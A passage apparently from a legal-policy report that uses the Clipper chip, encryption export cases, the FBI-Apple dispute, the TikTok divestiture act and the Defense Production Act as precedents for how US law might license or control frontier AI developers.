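3. The chip also sent a block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the serial number and a copy of the temporary key, locked with the chip's secret key.
4. Police with legal authority to tap the line read the serial number and took it to both agencies. With both parts they could rebuild the chip's key, unlock the temporary key and listen.

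Officials could promote Clipper without a vote in Congress, though they did not claim the power to make anyone use it. They adopted it as a federal standard in February 1994, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation, and chose the Treasury and a Commerce Department agency as the key holders. They hoped that government purchases would make the chip cheap and common. Strict export limits on rival products gave companies another reason to adopt it.

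Civil-liberties groups did not trust the government with the keys, and manufacturers doubted that foreigners would buy phones that the US government could tap. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, then found that the receiving chip would accept any access field with a valid 16-bit checksum, a number used to detect errors. A random field would pass about once in 65,536 tries, and Blaze's computer could find one that passed in under an hour. The sender could then use the chip's encryption while transmitting a field that the police could not use for decryption.

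EFF, a digital-rights group, attributes Clipper's failure to public opposition as well as the flaw, and says the proposal was dead by 1996. The flaw embarrassed the government, but Blaze's method of exploiting it was too slow for ordinary phone calls. Poor sales of the phones outside the government probably mattered more. No court ruled on Clipper.

### Export controls on strong encryption

The administration kept the idea of key escrow and tried to spread it through export licences. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how supporters of escrow also began to present it as a safeguard for users who lost their keys.

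Export law treated strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. Officials readily approved mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough that in 1995 a French researcher broke a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days. Americans could get a version with 128-bit keys, which would have taken 2^88 times as long to search.

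In late 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. Companies could now export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

The FBI also wanted Congress to require access to encrypted messages inside the United States. The House Intelligence Committee approved such a requirement in September 1997, but the Commerce Committee rejected a similar one 35 to 16. Bob Goodlatte, a Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, sponsored the SAFE bill to loosen export controls and ban mandatory key escrow. By 1999 it had 258 cosponsors in the House, 40 more than a majority but 32 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

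The bill never reached a floor vote. In September 1999 the administration announced that it would relax the controls itself, and its January 2000 rules let companies export most strong encryption after a single technical review. People could post source code online if they notified the government.

The study *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four scholarly explanations for the end of key escrow: the spread of public knowledge about cryptography, lawsuits, disagreement in Congress, and companies' fear of losing foreign sales. It quotes two scholars who thought the White House withdrew Clipper because Congress would otherwise have killed it with the SAFE bill. The bill better explains why the government relaxed export controls than why it abandoned the chip, which was already failing when Goodlatte introduced the bill in 1996. The president could have vetoed the bill, and Congress probably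 would not have overridden him. He relaxed the controls anyway, most likely because foreign companies were selling strong encryption, so the controls cost American firms business without keeping the technology from anyone determined to get it.

### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials said he needed an export licence, even for the academic paper explaining the method, though they later dropped their claim over the paper. Posting the code online counted as an export because foreigners could read it. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explains that an exporter could rarely challenge such a decision in court except on constitutional grounds, so Bernstein sued under the First Amendment.

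Judge Fletcher (1999) ruled for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, writing for a two-to-one majority. People write and read programs as source code, which a computer must translate into object code, a string of ones and zeros, before running it. Fletcher found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a machine. She replied that expression does not lose its protection because it has some practical function.

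The licensing rules were therefore a prior restraint, and Fletcher tested them against three safeguards that the Supreme Court had required in a 1965 case on film censorship, *Freedman v. Maryland*:

- The restraint may last only for a short, specified period.
- A court must be able to review it quickly.
- The censor must go to court to suppress the speech, and must prove the case there.

Judge Fletcher ruled against the export rules because they set no firm time limit and did not let applicants appeal to a judge. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application but could refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow and that much software is not expressive. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought most people want encryption code for what it does and have no interest in reading it. He would have treated exporting it as conduct and let Bernstein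 challenge the rules only as they applied to him.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, withdrew the ruling in September 1999 so that more judges could rehear the case, but the new export rules then made the rehearing unnecessary. A trial judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003, after the government said it would not apply the rules to Bernstein's research.

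Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed chapter of his textbook but said an electronic version containing the same code would need a licence. In April 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin held for a unanimous Sixth Circuit that the First Amendment protects source code. That holding binds federal courts in four states. He thought judges should consider the code's practical function when deciding whether a restriction is justified. But he sent the case back for a decision under the newly relaxed export rules, so the appeals court never decided whether the controls were constitutional.

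These cases give only partial support to the idea that courts will block licensing. Two appeals courts agreed with the professors that code is speech, but officials changed the rules before either court made a final decision on licensing. The government conceded a good deal in practice but preserved its legal arguments for future cases.

### The FBI's order to Apple

In December 2015, a married couple killed fourteen people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone but could not unlock it. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it imposed growing delays between guesses. In February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to write software that would remove these protections and let the FBI enter guesses from a computer. At about 80 milliseconds a guess, trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would have taken roughly 13 minutes.

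The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. But that company already had the equipment, whereas Apple estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to write new software. Apple argued that this burden was unreasonable and that the software would endanger every iPhone if it leaked. It added that Congress had required phone companies to make their networks easy to tap but had not imposed a similar duty on Apple. Finally, Apple argued that code is speech, so the order would force it to speak.

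Later that month James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, refused to make Apple unlock a drug dealer's phone. He treated Congress's choices as evidence against the government's claim to that power, much as the Supreme Court had done with Truman's claim in 1952. His decision did not bind other judges. The day before the hearing in the California case, the FBI said that an outside party had shown it another way into that phone. A week later it got in through a flaw in Apple's security and dropped the case, so the dispute ended without a court ruling on whether the government can compel a company to write software. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that an FBI unit had not asked all its contractors for help before officials told the court they needed Apple.

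Congress did not settle the question either. Senators Richard Burr, a Republican, and Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, circulated a bill that would have required companies to provide readable data when a court ordered it. The White House did not endorse it, Senator Ron Wyden promised to filibuster it, and it never became law.

### Why the coalition succeeded

People who agreed on little else opposed encryption controls. Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union represented Junger, according to ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, and the American Association of University Professors filed a supporting brief with a free-speech centre. Software companies lobbied for the SAFE bill because they were losing foreign sales. Conservative Republicans such as Senator John Ashcroft and liberal Democrats such as Senator Patrick Leahy wanted looser controls. In 2016 Google, Microsoft and Facebook filed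 briefs supporting Apple, although all three competed with it in some way.

The coalition's professors made sympathetic plaintiffs, its civil-liberties groups supplied lawyers, its companies had money and access to legislators, and its cryptographers could show that the controls did not work. The coalition did not need public opinion on its side. In February 2016, Pew found that 51 percent of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38 percent thought it should not. To stop new requirements, such as the Burr–Feinstein bill, the coalition only had to block them at one stage of the approval process, but removing the existing export controls took most of a decade.

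A coalition against AI licensing would probably be less united than the one against Clipper. Free-speech groups are already involved, including FIRE, which objects to compulsory disclosures and to laws that push developers to limit what their models can do. But some AI companies have asked for regulation, and many of the technical experts who worry about dangerous models want more government control, whereas almost no independent cryptographer wanted Clipper. Encryption was also easy to defend on principle because it protected ordinary people from surveillance, while a licence for frontier models would directly burden only a few very large companies.

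### Are training code, weights and outputs speech?

Training code has the best claim to protection, because engineers write it in ordinary programming languages and discuss it with each other. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect it for that reason. A researcher who publishes a training method is in much the same position as Bernstein, but a company that only runs the code on its own computers has a weaker argument.

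Scholars disagree more about model weights. Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that there is no general right to distribute weights, since humans neither write them nor can read them. Trevino and Nikolich reach a similar conclusion in *Securing the Weights* (2026), describing the release of weights as conduct. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, which they think the *Bernstein* court refused to protect, but the court expressed no opinion on object code.

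Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view. He describes a language model's weights as data that represent a huge body of human speech, which developers carefully selected. The Supreme Court said in 2024 that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is expressive, even when algorithms sort it. He also argues that it does not matter that weights are unreadable, because a music file is also unreadable until a machine decodes it.

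The comparison with music answers the point about readability well, but a music file decodes into a song somebody recorded, while a model produces replies that nobody composed. Paradis is more persuasive about laws that dictate what goes into a model. A law that barred developers from training a model only on Fox News transcripts would plainly target a point of view, unlike a law against releasing a model that can break into power stations.

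In the most important recent ruling, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the Third Circuit considered a state ban on distributing files for 3D-printed firearms to unlicensed people. Judge Krause (2026) held for the court that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. A court must look at what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code conveys. The publisher lost because its complaint did not give enough of these facts.

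Under this test, the same weights might count as speech in one setting and not in another. A university that released a small model for others to study would have some evidence of expression, while a company that sent weights to a customer's server for use in answering support tickets would have very little.

Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code needs any such extra evidence, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). By early December the Court had not said whether it would hear the case. If it does, its decision could settle much of the argument about weights, even without mentioning AI.

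Whether AI outputs are protected speech is a separate question, which arises because people read them. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that many are protected. He notes that the first court to consider the issue said in 2025 that it was "not prepared" to decide, and that the case then settled. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* goes further and argues that most current proposals to restrict chatbots would fail in court. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, is sceptical and asks who is speaking. Mark and Scher answer that the user speaks through the model, as a writer does through any other tool. Their argument is more convincing when someone uses a model to draft a speech than when a model acts for hours without supervision.

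### Would licensing a model be a prior restraint?

If courts decide that releasing a model is speech, Congress could still require a licence for release, but the law would need safeguards like those in *Freedman*. Mark and Scher distinguish this kind of licensing from an outright ban on publication, which is much harder to justify. The order against *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article was such a ban.

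A law could give an agency 60 days to examine a new model and require it, if it wants to stop the release, to go to court within that time and prove that the model is dangerous. This would probably satisfy *Freedman*. Safety licensing, however, usually puts the burden of proof on the company. A drug company has to prove that its product is safe before selling it, and Mark and Scher want AI developers to make a similar case. They also list a burden of proof on the government among the safeguards a licence may need, but a law could not easily do both. If regulators cannot yet tell whether a model is safe, who bears the burden of proof would often decide whether the model is released.

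Congress could avoid most of these requirements with a content-neutral rule, which applies regardless of the ideas expressed. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a city's permit system for events in parks did not need the *Freedman* procedures, though officials still needed clear standards. A content-neutral rule faces intermediate scrutiny, which means the government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the rule must not restrict much more speech than necessary. As Martin wrote in *Junger*, the harms the rule addresses must also be "real, not merely conjectural", and the rule must reduce them directly and materially.

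The evidence of harm is better than when Mark and Scher wrote in 2025, since Anthropic has withheld a model from general release because of its hacking abilities. It may be harder to show that a rule would reduce that harm. If people could download a similar model from China, a company could argue that the licence burdened Americans without making anyone safer, as the software industry argued about encryption.

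The choice of safety test could also affect how a court treats a rule. Testing whether a model can break into a computer network measures what the model does, while testing whether it will explain how to make a biological weapon measures what it says. Mark and Scher think a court might well treat a rule based on the second kind of test as content-based. The rule would then face strict scrutiny, which requires it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing mass death is clearly a compelling interest, so most of the argument would be about whether the rule is narrowly tailored.

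Requiring a licence to train a model should be easier to defend than requiring one to release it. In *Bernstein*, Fletcher contrasted the export rules with building permits, which apply to everyone and give officials little chance to censor. Requiring a permit for any computing job above a certain size looks similar to requiring a building permit, as long as officials do not ask what the model will say.

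Reporting requirements raise the opposite problem because they compel speech. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) discuss a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, a judge refused to block the law but applied a stricter test than courts have usually applied to factual disclosures. xAI appealed. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about a product and avoid making companies give opinions on contested subjects.

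An order to change a model would raise again the question left open by Apple's dispute with the FBI. If an act of Congress clearly authorised the order, a company could no longer rely on the limits of the All Writs Act and would need a constitutional argument. Apple's speech argument was fairly weak, because the code would have given instructions to a phone and conveyed nothing to a reader. An AI company ordered to retrain its chatbot to give different answers on a political subject could make a much stronger speech argument. The argument against an order to make a model write working cyberattacks for the military would fall between these two in strength. A company that lost government business after refusing an order might also claim retaliation for its speech, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon in 2026.

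## The law forcing the sale of TikTok, 2024–2026

In April 2024 Congress ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of TikTok, a video app with 170 million users in the United States, or lose access to the American market. The measure passed both chambers by large margins, President Biden signed it, and the Supreme Court upheld it without dissent. President Trump then refused to enforce it for a year while he arranged a sale on terms he approved.

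### The failed orders of 2020

Trump had first tried to act against TikTok without Congress. In August 2020 he issued an order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law he later used for tariffs, and the Commerce Department listed the dealings with ByteDance that it would forbid. Federal judges in Washington, D.C., and Pennsylvania blocked the list before it took effect, because the law does not let presidents restrict personal communications or the exchange of material such as films and photographs. Most of what people do on TikTok falls into these categories.

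A second order that month required ByteDance to sell its American operations. ByteDance challenged it in court, and in February 2021 the court paused the case so that the Biden administration could negotiate. ByteDance spent two years offering safeguards in place of a sale, but officials decided these would not reduce the risk enough. By 2023 the government had banned the app only from federal devices, under an act passed in December 2022.

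### What the 2024 act required

The act does not punish anyone for using TikTok. It forbids companies to "distribute, maintain, or update" a foreign adversary controlled application in the United States, and so applies mainly to app stores and to the firms that host an app's data. An app can fall under the act in two ways:

- ByteDance, TikTok or one of their subsidiaries or successors operates it. The act names both companies, so the president did not have to make any finding about them.
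- A company controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea operates it, and the president finds, after public notice and a report to Congress, that it poses a significant threat to national security. The app must let users share content and have more than a million monthly users.

A company counts as foreign-controlled if it is headquartered in one of those countries, if owners based there hold at least 20 percent of it, or if it takes direction from such owners.

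TikTok could avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture". For a sale to qualify, the president had to determine that a foreign adversary would no longer control the app, and that its American business would have no "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including any cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos. ByteDance had 270 days to sell, until 19 January 2025. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was making real progress.

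The maximum penalty was $5,000 for each American user who reached the app because of a violation. An app store that served all of TikTok's users could in theory have owed:

$5,000 × 170 million users = $850 billion

No court would be likely to impose that much, but the figure was large enough to make even Apple and Google cautious.

### How the bill got through

The House debated the *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (Congressional Record, 2024) under suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and bars amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. The House passed the bill on 13 March 2024 by 352 votes to 65. TikTok had urged its users to call their representatives, and the volume of calls seems to have convinced some members that the app had too much influence.

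The bill then stalled in the Senate, where some members thought the original deadline of about six months was too short. In April the House lengthened the deadline and put the measure into a package of military aid. Senators who wanted to help Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan could no longer reject the TikTok provisions without delaying the aid. As the law firm Pillsbury notes, the Senate passed the package on 23 April and Biden signed it the next day. The vote was 79 to 18, easily enough to overcome a filibuster. But senators were voting on the whole package, so the House vote in March is better evidence of what legislators thought about TikTok.

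### *TikTok v. Garland*

TikTok and a group of its users sued under the First Amendment. In December 2024 three appeals judges in Washington upheld the act (Ginsburg and Srinivasan 2024). Judge Douglas Ginsburg assumed that strict scrutiny applied and found that the act passed even that test, while Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan, writing separately, thought intermediate scrutiny was enough.

The Supreme Court heard the appeal on 10 January 2025 and ruled a week later, two days before the deadline. Its unsigned opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. The act regulated who controlled a company, and TikTok could not cite a case in which the Court had treated such a rule as a direct restriction on speech. But an effective ban would burden the expression of the app's 170 million users.

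The Court then chose intermediate scrutiny because the act did not depend on what anyone said on TikTok. The company could not have escaped the act by changing its videos, and the government's main reason for it, to stop China from collecting Americans' personal data, was also unrelated to their content. TikTok could read the contact list of any user who gave it access, including names, photos and job titles, and Chinese law can require companies to hand over such data. TikTok replied that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to spy. The justices deferred to Congress on that point, requiring only a reasonable inference that China might take the data, not proof that it already had.

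The government also argued that China could secretly alter what Americans saw. This looks much more like a concern about content than data protection does, but the Court declined to say whether it was one. It held that Congress would have passed the act for data protection alone. That conclusion is doubtful, since the act also forbids cooperation on the recommendation algorithm and many of its supporters talked about propaganda. The Court answered that ByteDance used American data to train the algorithm in China, so the two problems were hard to separate.

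Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the First Amendment clearly applied. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that the act was content-neutral but thought it served a compelling interest and was suitably tailored to it. He was glad that his colleagues had not endorsed the argument about manipulation, writing that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion". The justices refused to consider classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers had not seen.

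### A year without enforcement

According to McBrien's *In TikTok v. Garland, Supreme Court Sends Good Vibes for Privacy Laws* (2025), Biden's officials left enforcement to the incoming administration. TikTok shut itself down on the evening of 18 January and returned the next day, after Trump promised to delay the ban. He had changed his mind about the app since 2020 and used it in his campaign.

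On his first day in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the act until 5 April 2025. He did not use the act's 90-day extension, which would have required him to certify progress towards a sale. Further orders moved the date to 19 June, 17 September and 16 December, and then to 23 January 2026. Together, the orders delayed enforcement for about a year, about four times the 90 days that Congress had allowed.

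Apple and Google did not restore TikTok to their app stores until 13 February 2025, and Geek News Central (2025) cites reports that they were worried about liability. Attorney General Pam Bondi sent letters to reassure them and other companies, and in some she wrote that the Justice Department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" for violations during the delay. She also argued that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the president's duties in foreign affairs, and that the act should not be read as limiting those duties.

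In *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, Rozenshtein (2025) answers that the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and that the act is too clear to contain an unwritten exception. In 2015 the Supreme Court let a president disregard a statute about passports, but only because presidents alone decide which foreign governments and borders to recognise. This seems right, because if a general appeal to foreign affairs were enough, a president could suspend almost any law on trade or sanctions. Rozenshtein also doubts that Bondi's promises would bind a later administration. The usual time limit for federal civil penalties is five years, so a president who took office in January 2029 could still sue over violations committed in early 2025.

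### The sale

In September 2025, Trump declared in the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* that a planned joint venture would be a qualified divestiture. The deal closed in January 2026. The software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX are the managing investors and together hold 45 percent of the new company. ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent, just under the act's limit, and other investors own 35.1 percent. Most of the directors are American. Oracle stores American users' data, and the venture is retraining the recommendation algorithm on that data.

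ByteDance gave up less than the word "sale" suggests. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) reports that ByteDance is still the largest single shareholder in the venture, and that TikTok's existing American entities keep the advertising and e-commerce businesses. The think tank FDD (2026), which had supported the act in court, objects that ByteDance also keeps control of the source code and might still manipulate what users see. Gordon's *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (2026) finds the arrangement a lot like one that ByteDance had proposed years earlier. Holding less than 20 percent satisfies only one part of the act, which also bans any operational relationship with ByteDance, and that is much harder to check from outside. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat who had called the act rushed, complained in a letter to the venture (Markey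 2026) that after four months it had disclosed little about its safeguards.

The administration has since treated the matter as settled. In July 2026 the Justice Department considered whether officials could put the app back on their work phones, although the 2022 act bans apps from any entity "owned by" ByteDance. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) interprets "owned" as controlled, and concludes that ByteDance's 19.9 percent stake does not amount to ownership. Many of its facts come from a letter by the joint venture's lawyer. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) ridicules this reading, but the reading is defensible, since few people would say that a minority shareholder owns a company. On 10 August, Vought's *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026) told agencies that they could use TikTok again.

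One lawsuit against the delays and the sale is still pending. Two software engineers with shares in TikTok's competitors filed it in March 2026, and a former employee joined them under a pseudonym. They allege that Trump rejected a lawful bid worth $6 billion more because the bidders had not supported him financially. In the *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), they say the former employee has detailed knowledge of continuing ties between TikTok's American business and ByteDance. No court has tested these allegations. The government replies that the petitioners sued too late and cannot show that its actions harmed them. In July the appeals court left those objections for the judges who will hear the full case, and it had not ruled by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*.

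### Why nobody made the president enforce the act

Both votes on the TikTok act were large enough to override a veto. Trump could therefore have lost a fight over whether the act should exist, but he could still stop it from operating by not enforcing it. Enforcement is a further veto point that the president alone controls, even after Congress has voted and all appeals have ended.

Courts are much better at stopping a president who acts without authority than at making one enforce a law. In 2020 the people who stood to lose the app could sue at once, and judges protected them within weeks. In 2025 the delay suited TikTok, its users and the app stores, while the people the act was meant to protect had suffered at most a small and uncertain harm, which is rarely enough for a lawsuit. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has also presumed that judges cannot review an official's decision not to enforce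 a law, though it left open an exception for agencies that abandon their duties altogether.

Presidents have always chosen which cases to pursue, because the government cannot prosecute everyone. The TikTok delays went well beyond that, since Congress had named the company and fixed the date, and enforcement would have taken little effort because Apple and Google were ready to obey. A second act telling the president to enforce the first would still have left him to choose whether to comply. Congress could have held up his nominees or cut off money he wanted, but it did neither.

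The act still had a large effect. ByteDance had refused to sell for more than four years, and it gave up majority control only when it faced a lawful ban. But although Congress had meant to compel the president to act, the threat of the ban gave Trump a stronger bargaining position than he had in 2020. He could suspend the ban for as long as that suited him in the negotiations, and the act let him decide whether the resulting sale was good enough.

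### American-owned AI companies

The act could not cover OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind unless owners from an adversary country acquired a large stake or took control. Congress would need a new law, which would be harder to pass. Hostility to China united legislators who disagree about most regulation, and few of them had a ByteDance factory or headquarters in their state or district. They could also cite the country's restrictions on foreign ownership of media, which *House Report 118-417* points out go back more than a century. The United States has no similar tradition of forcing Americans to sell their companies to other Americans on security grounds.

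The constitutional argument would be weaker too. The justices stressed that their decision was narrow and warned that "a law targeting any other speaker would by necessity entail a distinct inquiry". They relied on China's power over ByteDance to explain why Congress could single out one company. Without a foreign government involved, a law that named OpenAI would look more like punishment or favouritism, and the company could argue that Congress disliked what its chatbot said.

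Some of the Court's reasoning carries over to AI. The Court accepted a prediction of harm, which would help the government defend a law against AI dangers that have not yet occurred. It also doubted that rules about corporate control restrict speech. That would help the government defend limits on who may own an AI company, but it would help much less with a licence requirement for releasing a model, which again raises the dispute over whether code is speech. The closest parallel to the TikTok act would be a law requiring AI companies to protect their model weights from Chinese spies. Like that act, it would target what a foreign adversary might obtain, and it would apply regardless of the content the models produced.

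A forced sale would also do little about most AI risks. Moving TikTok to American owners could in principle solve the problem Congress had identified, but a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is as dangerous under one American owner as under another. Only a sale to the government would change much, and the government would then have to pay for it. TikTok's buyers supplied the money for that sale, so Congress did not have to.

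Supporters of AI controls could pass them the way the act passed, by attaching them to a bill that most senators feel they must support, such as the annual defence bill. They would also have to plan for a president who does not want to enforce the controls. Letting state attorneys general or competitors sue would help, although competitors would still have to show that a violation had harmed them. If only the Justice Department can enforce an AI licensing law, a president could use it against companies he dislikes and suspend it for those that cooperate with him.

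## The Defense Production Act and presidential orders on AI, 2023–2026

No law covers American AI developers the way the TikTok act covers TikTok, which Congress wrote for one company and which told the president what to do. A president who wants to control AI developers therefore has to find authority in older, more general statutes, most likely the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. President Biden used the DPA to make developers report on their largest models. President Trump cancelled that requirement on his first day back in office and has relied on the companies to agree to testing before release.

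### What remains of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA less than three months after the Korean War began. The act originally had seven titles, but Congress renewed only three in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

| Title | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | Putting defence orders first and allocating materials | In force |
| II | Requisitioning property | Lapsed in 1953 |
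| III | Paying companies to expand production | In force |
| IV | Controlling prices and wages | Lapsed in 1953 |
| V | Settling labour disputes | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VI | Controlling consumer and property loans | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VII | Gathering information, and other general provisions | In force |

Of the powers no longer in the Defense Production Act, those in Title II would be the most useful to a government that wanted to take over an industry. They would have allowed a president to take a company's computers and settle the price afterwards.

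Title I lets the president give priority to contracts he considers necessary for national defence. Companies must fill these priority orders before all others, and any company capable of filling one has to accept it. If a chipmaker has promised its next 10,000 chips to a cloud company and the Pentagon then places a priority order for 1,000, the Pentagon gets its chips first and pays for them. The cloud company waits for its last 1,000, and the act protects the chipmaker from a lawsuit over the delay. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 priority orders a year, most of them routine. Wilful refusal is a crime, with a maximum fine of only $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, which a large company would probably fear more than the fine.

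Title I also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The claim that he could monopolise the chips needed for frontier training rests on this clause. But before he can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. Advanced chips might well qualify. A trained model is harder to call scarce, because anyone who holds it can copy it, although the computing capacity to run it is limited.

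Under Title III, the government can support companies with loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026), and two weeks later Trump formally declared energy shortfalls a risk to national defence (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the DPA since the 2020 fiscal year (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone. That amount would pay for many power plants or chip factories, but it is small compared with what private investors spend on AI.

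Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president demand information from companies, by subpoena if necessary, to administer the act or to study whether industry can support national defence. Title VII also lets competitors make voluntary agreements, with government approval and some protection from antitrust law. AI companies could in principle use such an agreement to share security information.

The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* records that Congress has repeatedly widened the act's definition of national defence, which now extends well beyond weapons to include energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act*, a Cato Institute essay, that the act has become a general tool for presidents of both parties to subsidise the industries they favour. But Congress did much of the widening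 itself, so a company would struggle to argue that only traditional military uses are legal.

### When the act expires

Most of the DPA is temporary. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again from October to November 2025. The defence authorisation act of December 2025 then extended it to 30 September 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains. A stopgap spending bill moved the date to 11 December, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The Senate passed the bill by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and Trump signed it on 2 September. The act was therefore still in force in early December 2026, but would expire within days unless Congress extended it again.

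Four provisions of the Defense Production Act do not expire. They cover limits on wage and price controls, protection from liability, voluntary agreements and the review of foreign investments. If the rest of the Act lapsed, the president would lose the power to issue priority orders and demand information.

The DPA expires unless Congress renews it, so legislators can insist on narrowing the act in return for renewing it. To stop a president who acts alone, they would normally need enough votes to override his veto. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for H.R. 7688, which would extend the act to 2031 but allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. The new condition would probably restrain a president less than it seems to, because he declares national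 emergencies himself and dozens are already in effect.

### Biden's reporting requirement, 2023–2025

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long order on AI. Most of it gave instructions to federal agencies, but one section used the DPA's information power to place duties on private companies. A developer training, or planning to train, a sufficiently large model had to tell the Commerce Department about:

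- the training and how the company was protecting it
- who held the model's weights and how they were secured
- the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do dangerous things

Companies also had to report very large computing clusters and where they were.

The order set the threshold by the amount of computation used in training, at 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had probably used about a fifth of the general threshold. A cluster was large enough to report if it could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second, which would take around 100,000 of the leading AI chips of 2023. The time such a cluster would need to train a model at the threshold is:

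10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations a second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Real training runs reach well under half of a cluster's theoretical speed, so a month would be more realistic.

The legal argument for the reporting requirement was that the government needs to know what companies are building, and how well it works, to judge whether industry can supply the military with safe and reliable AI. Commerce had used the same power for decades to survey other industries. Critics replied that Congress had meant it to support production, and that an open-ended duty to report safety tests looked more like regulation of a commercial product. They had a fair point about the order's purpose, but the order would probably have survived a statutory challenge, because section 705 is broad and the order did not let officials stop anyone from training or releasing a model. A company could also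 have objected that compulsory reports violated the First Amendment, but none sued, so no court decided either question.

Critics also objected to the threshold itself, arguing that better algorithms would make it, and any size limit on data centres, a steadily worse guide to danger. Supporters answered that officials could measure computation before training finished, when nobody yet knew what the model could do. The order also let Commerce revise the threshold.

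The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never completed it. Republicans had promised in their platform that year to repeal Biden's order, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025 (Lewis Brisbois, 2026). He did not need a vote in Congress because Biden had issued the order without one.

In its last week, the Biden administration also issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models to most countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

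### Voluntary testing in 2026

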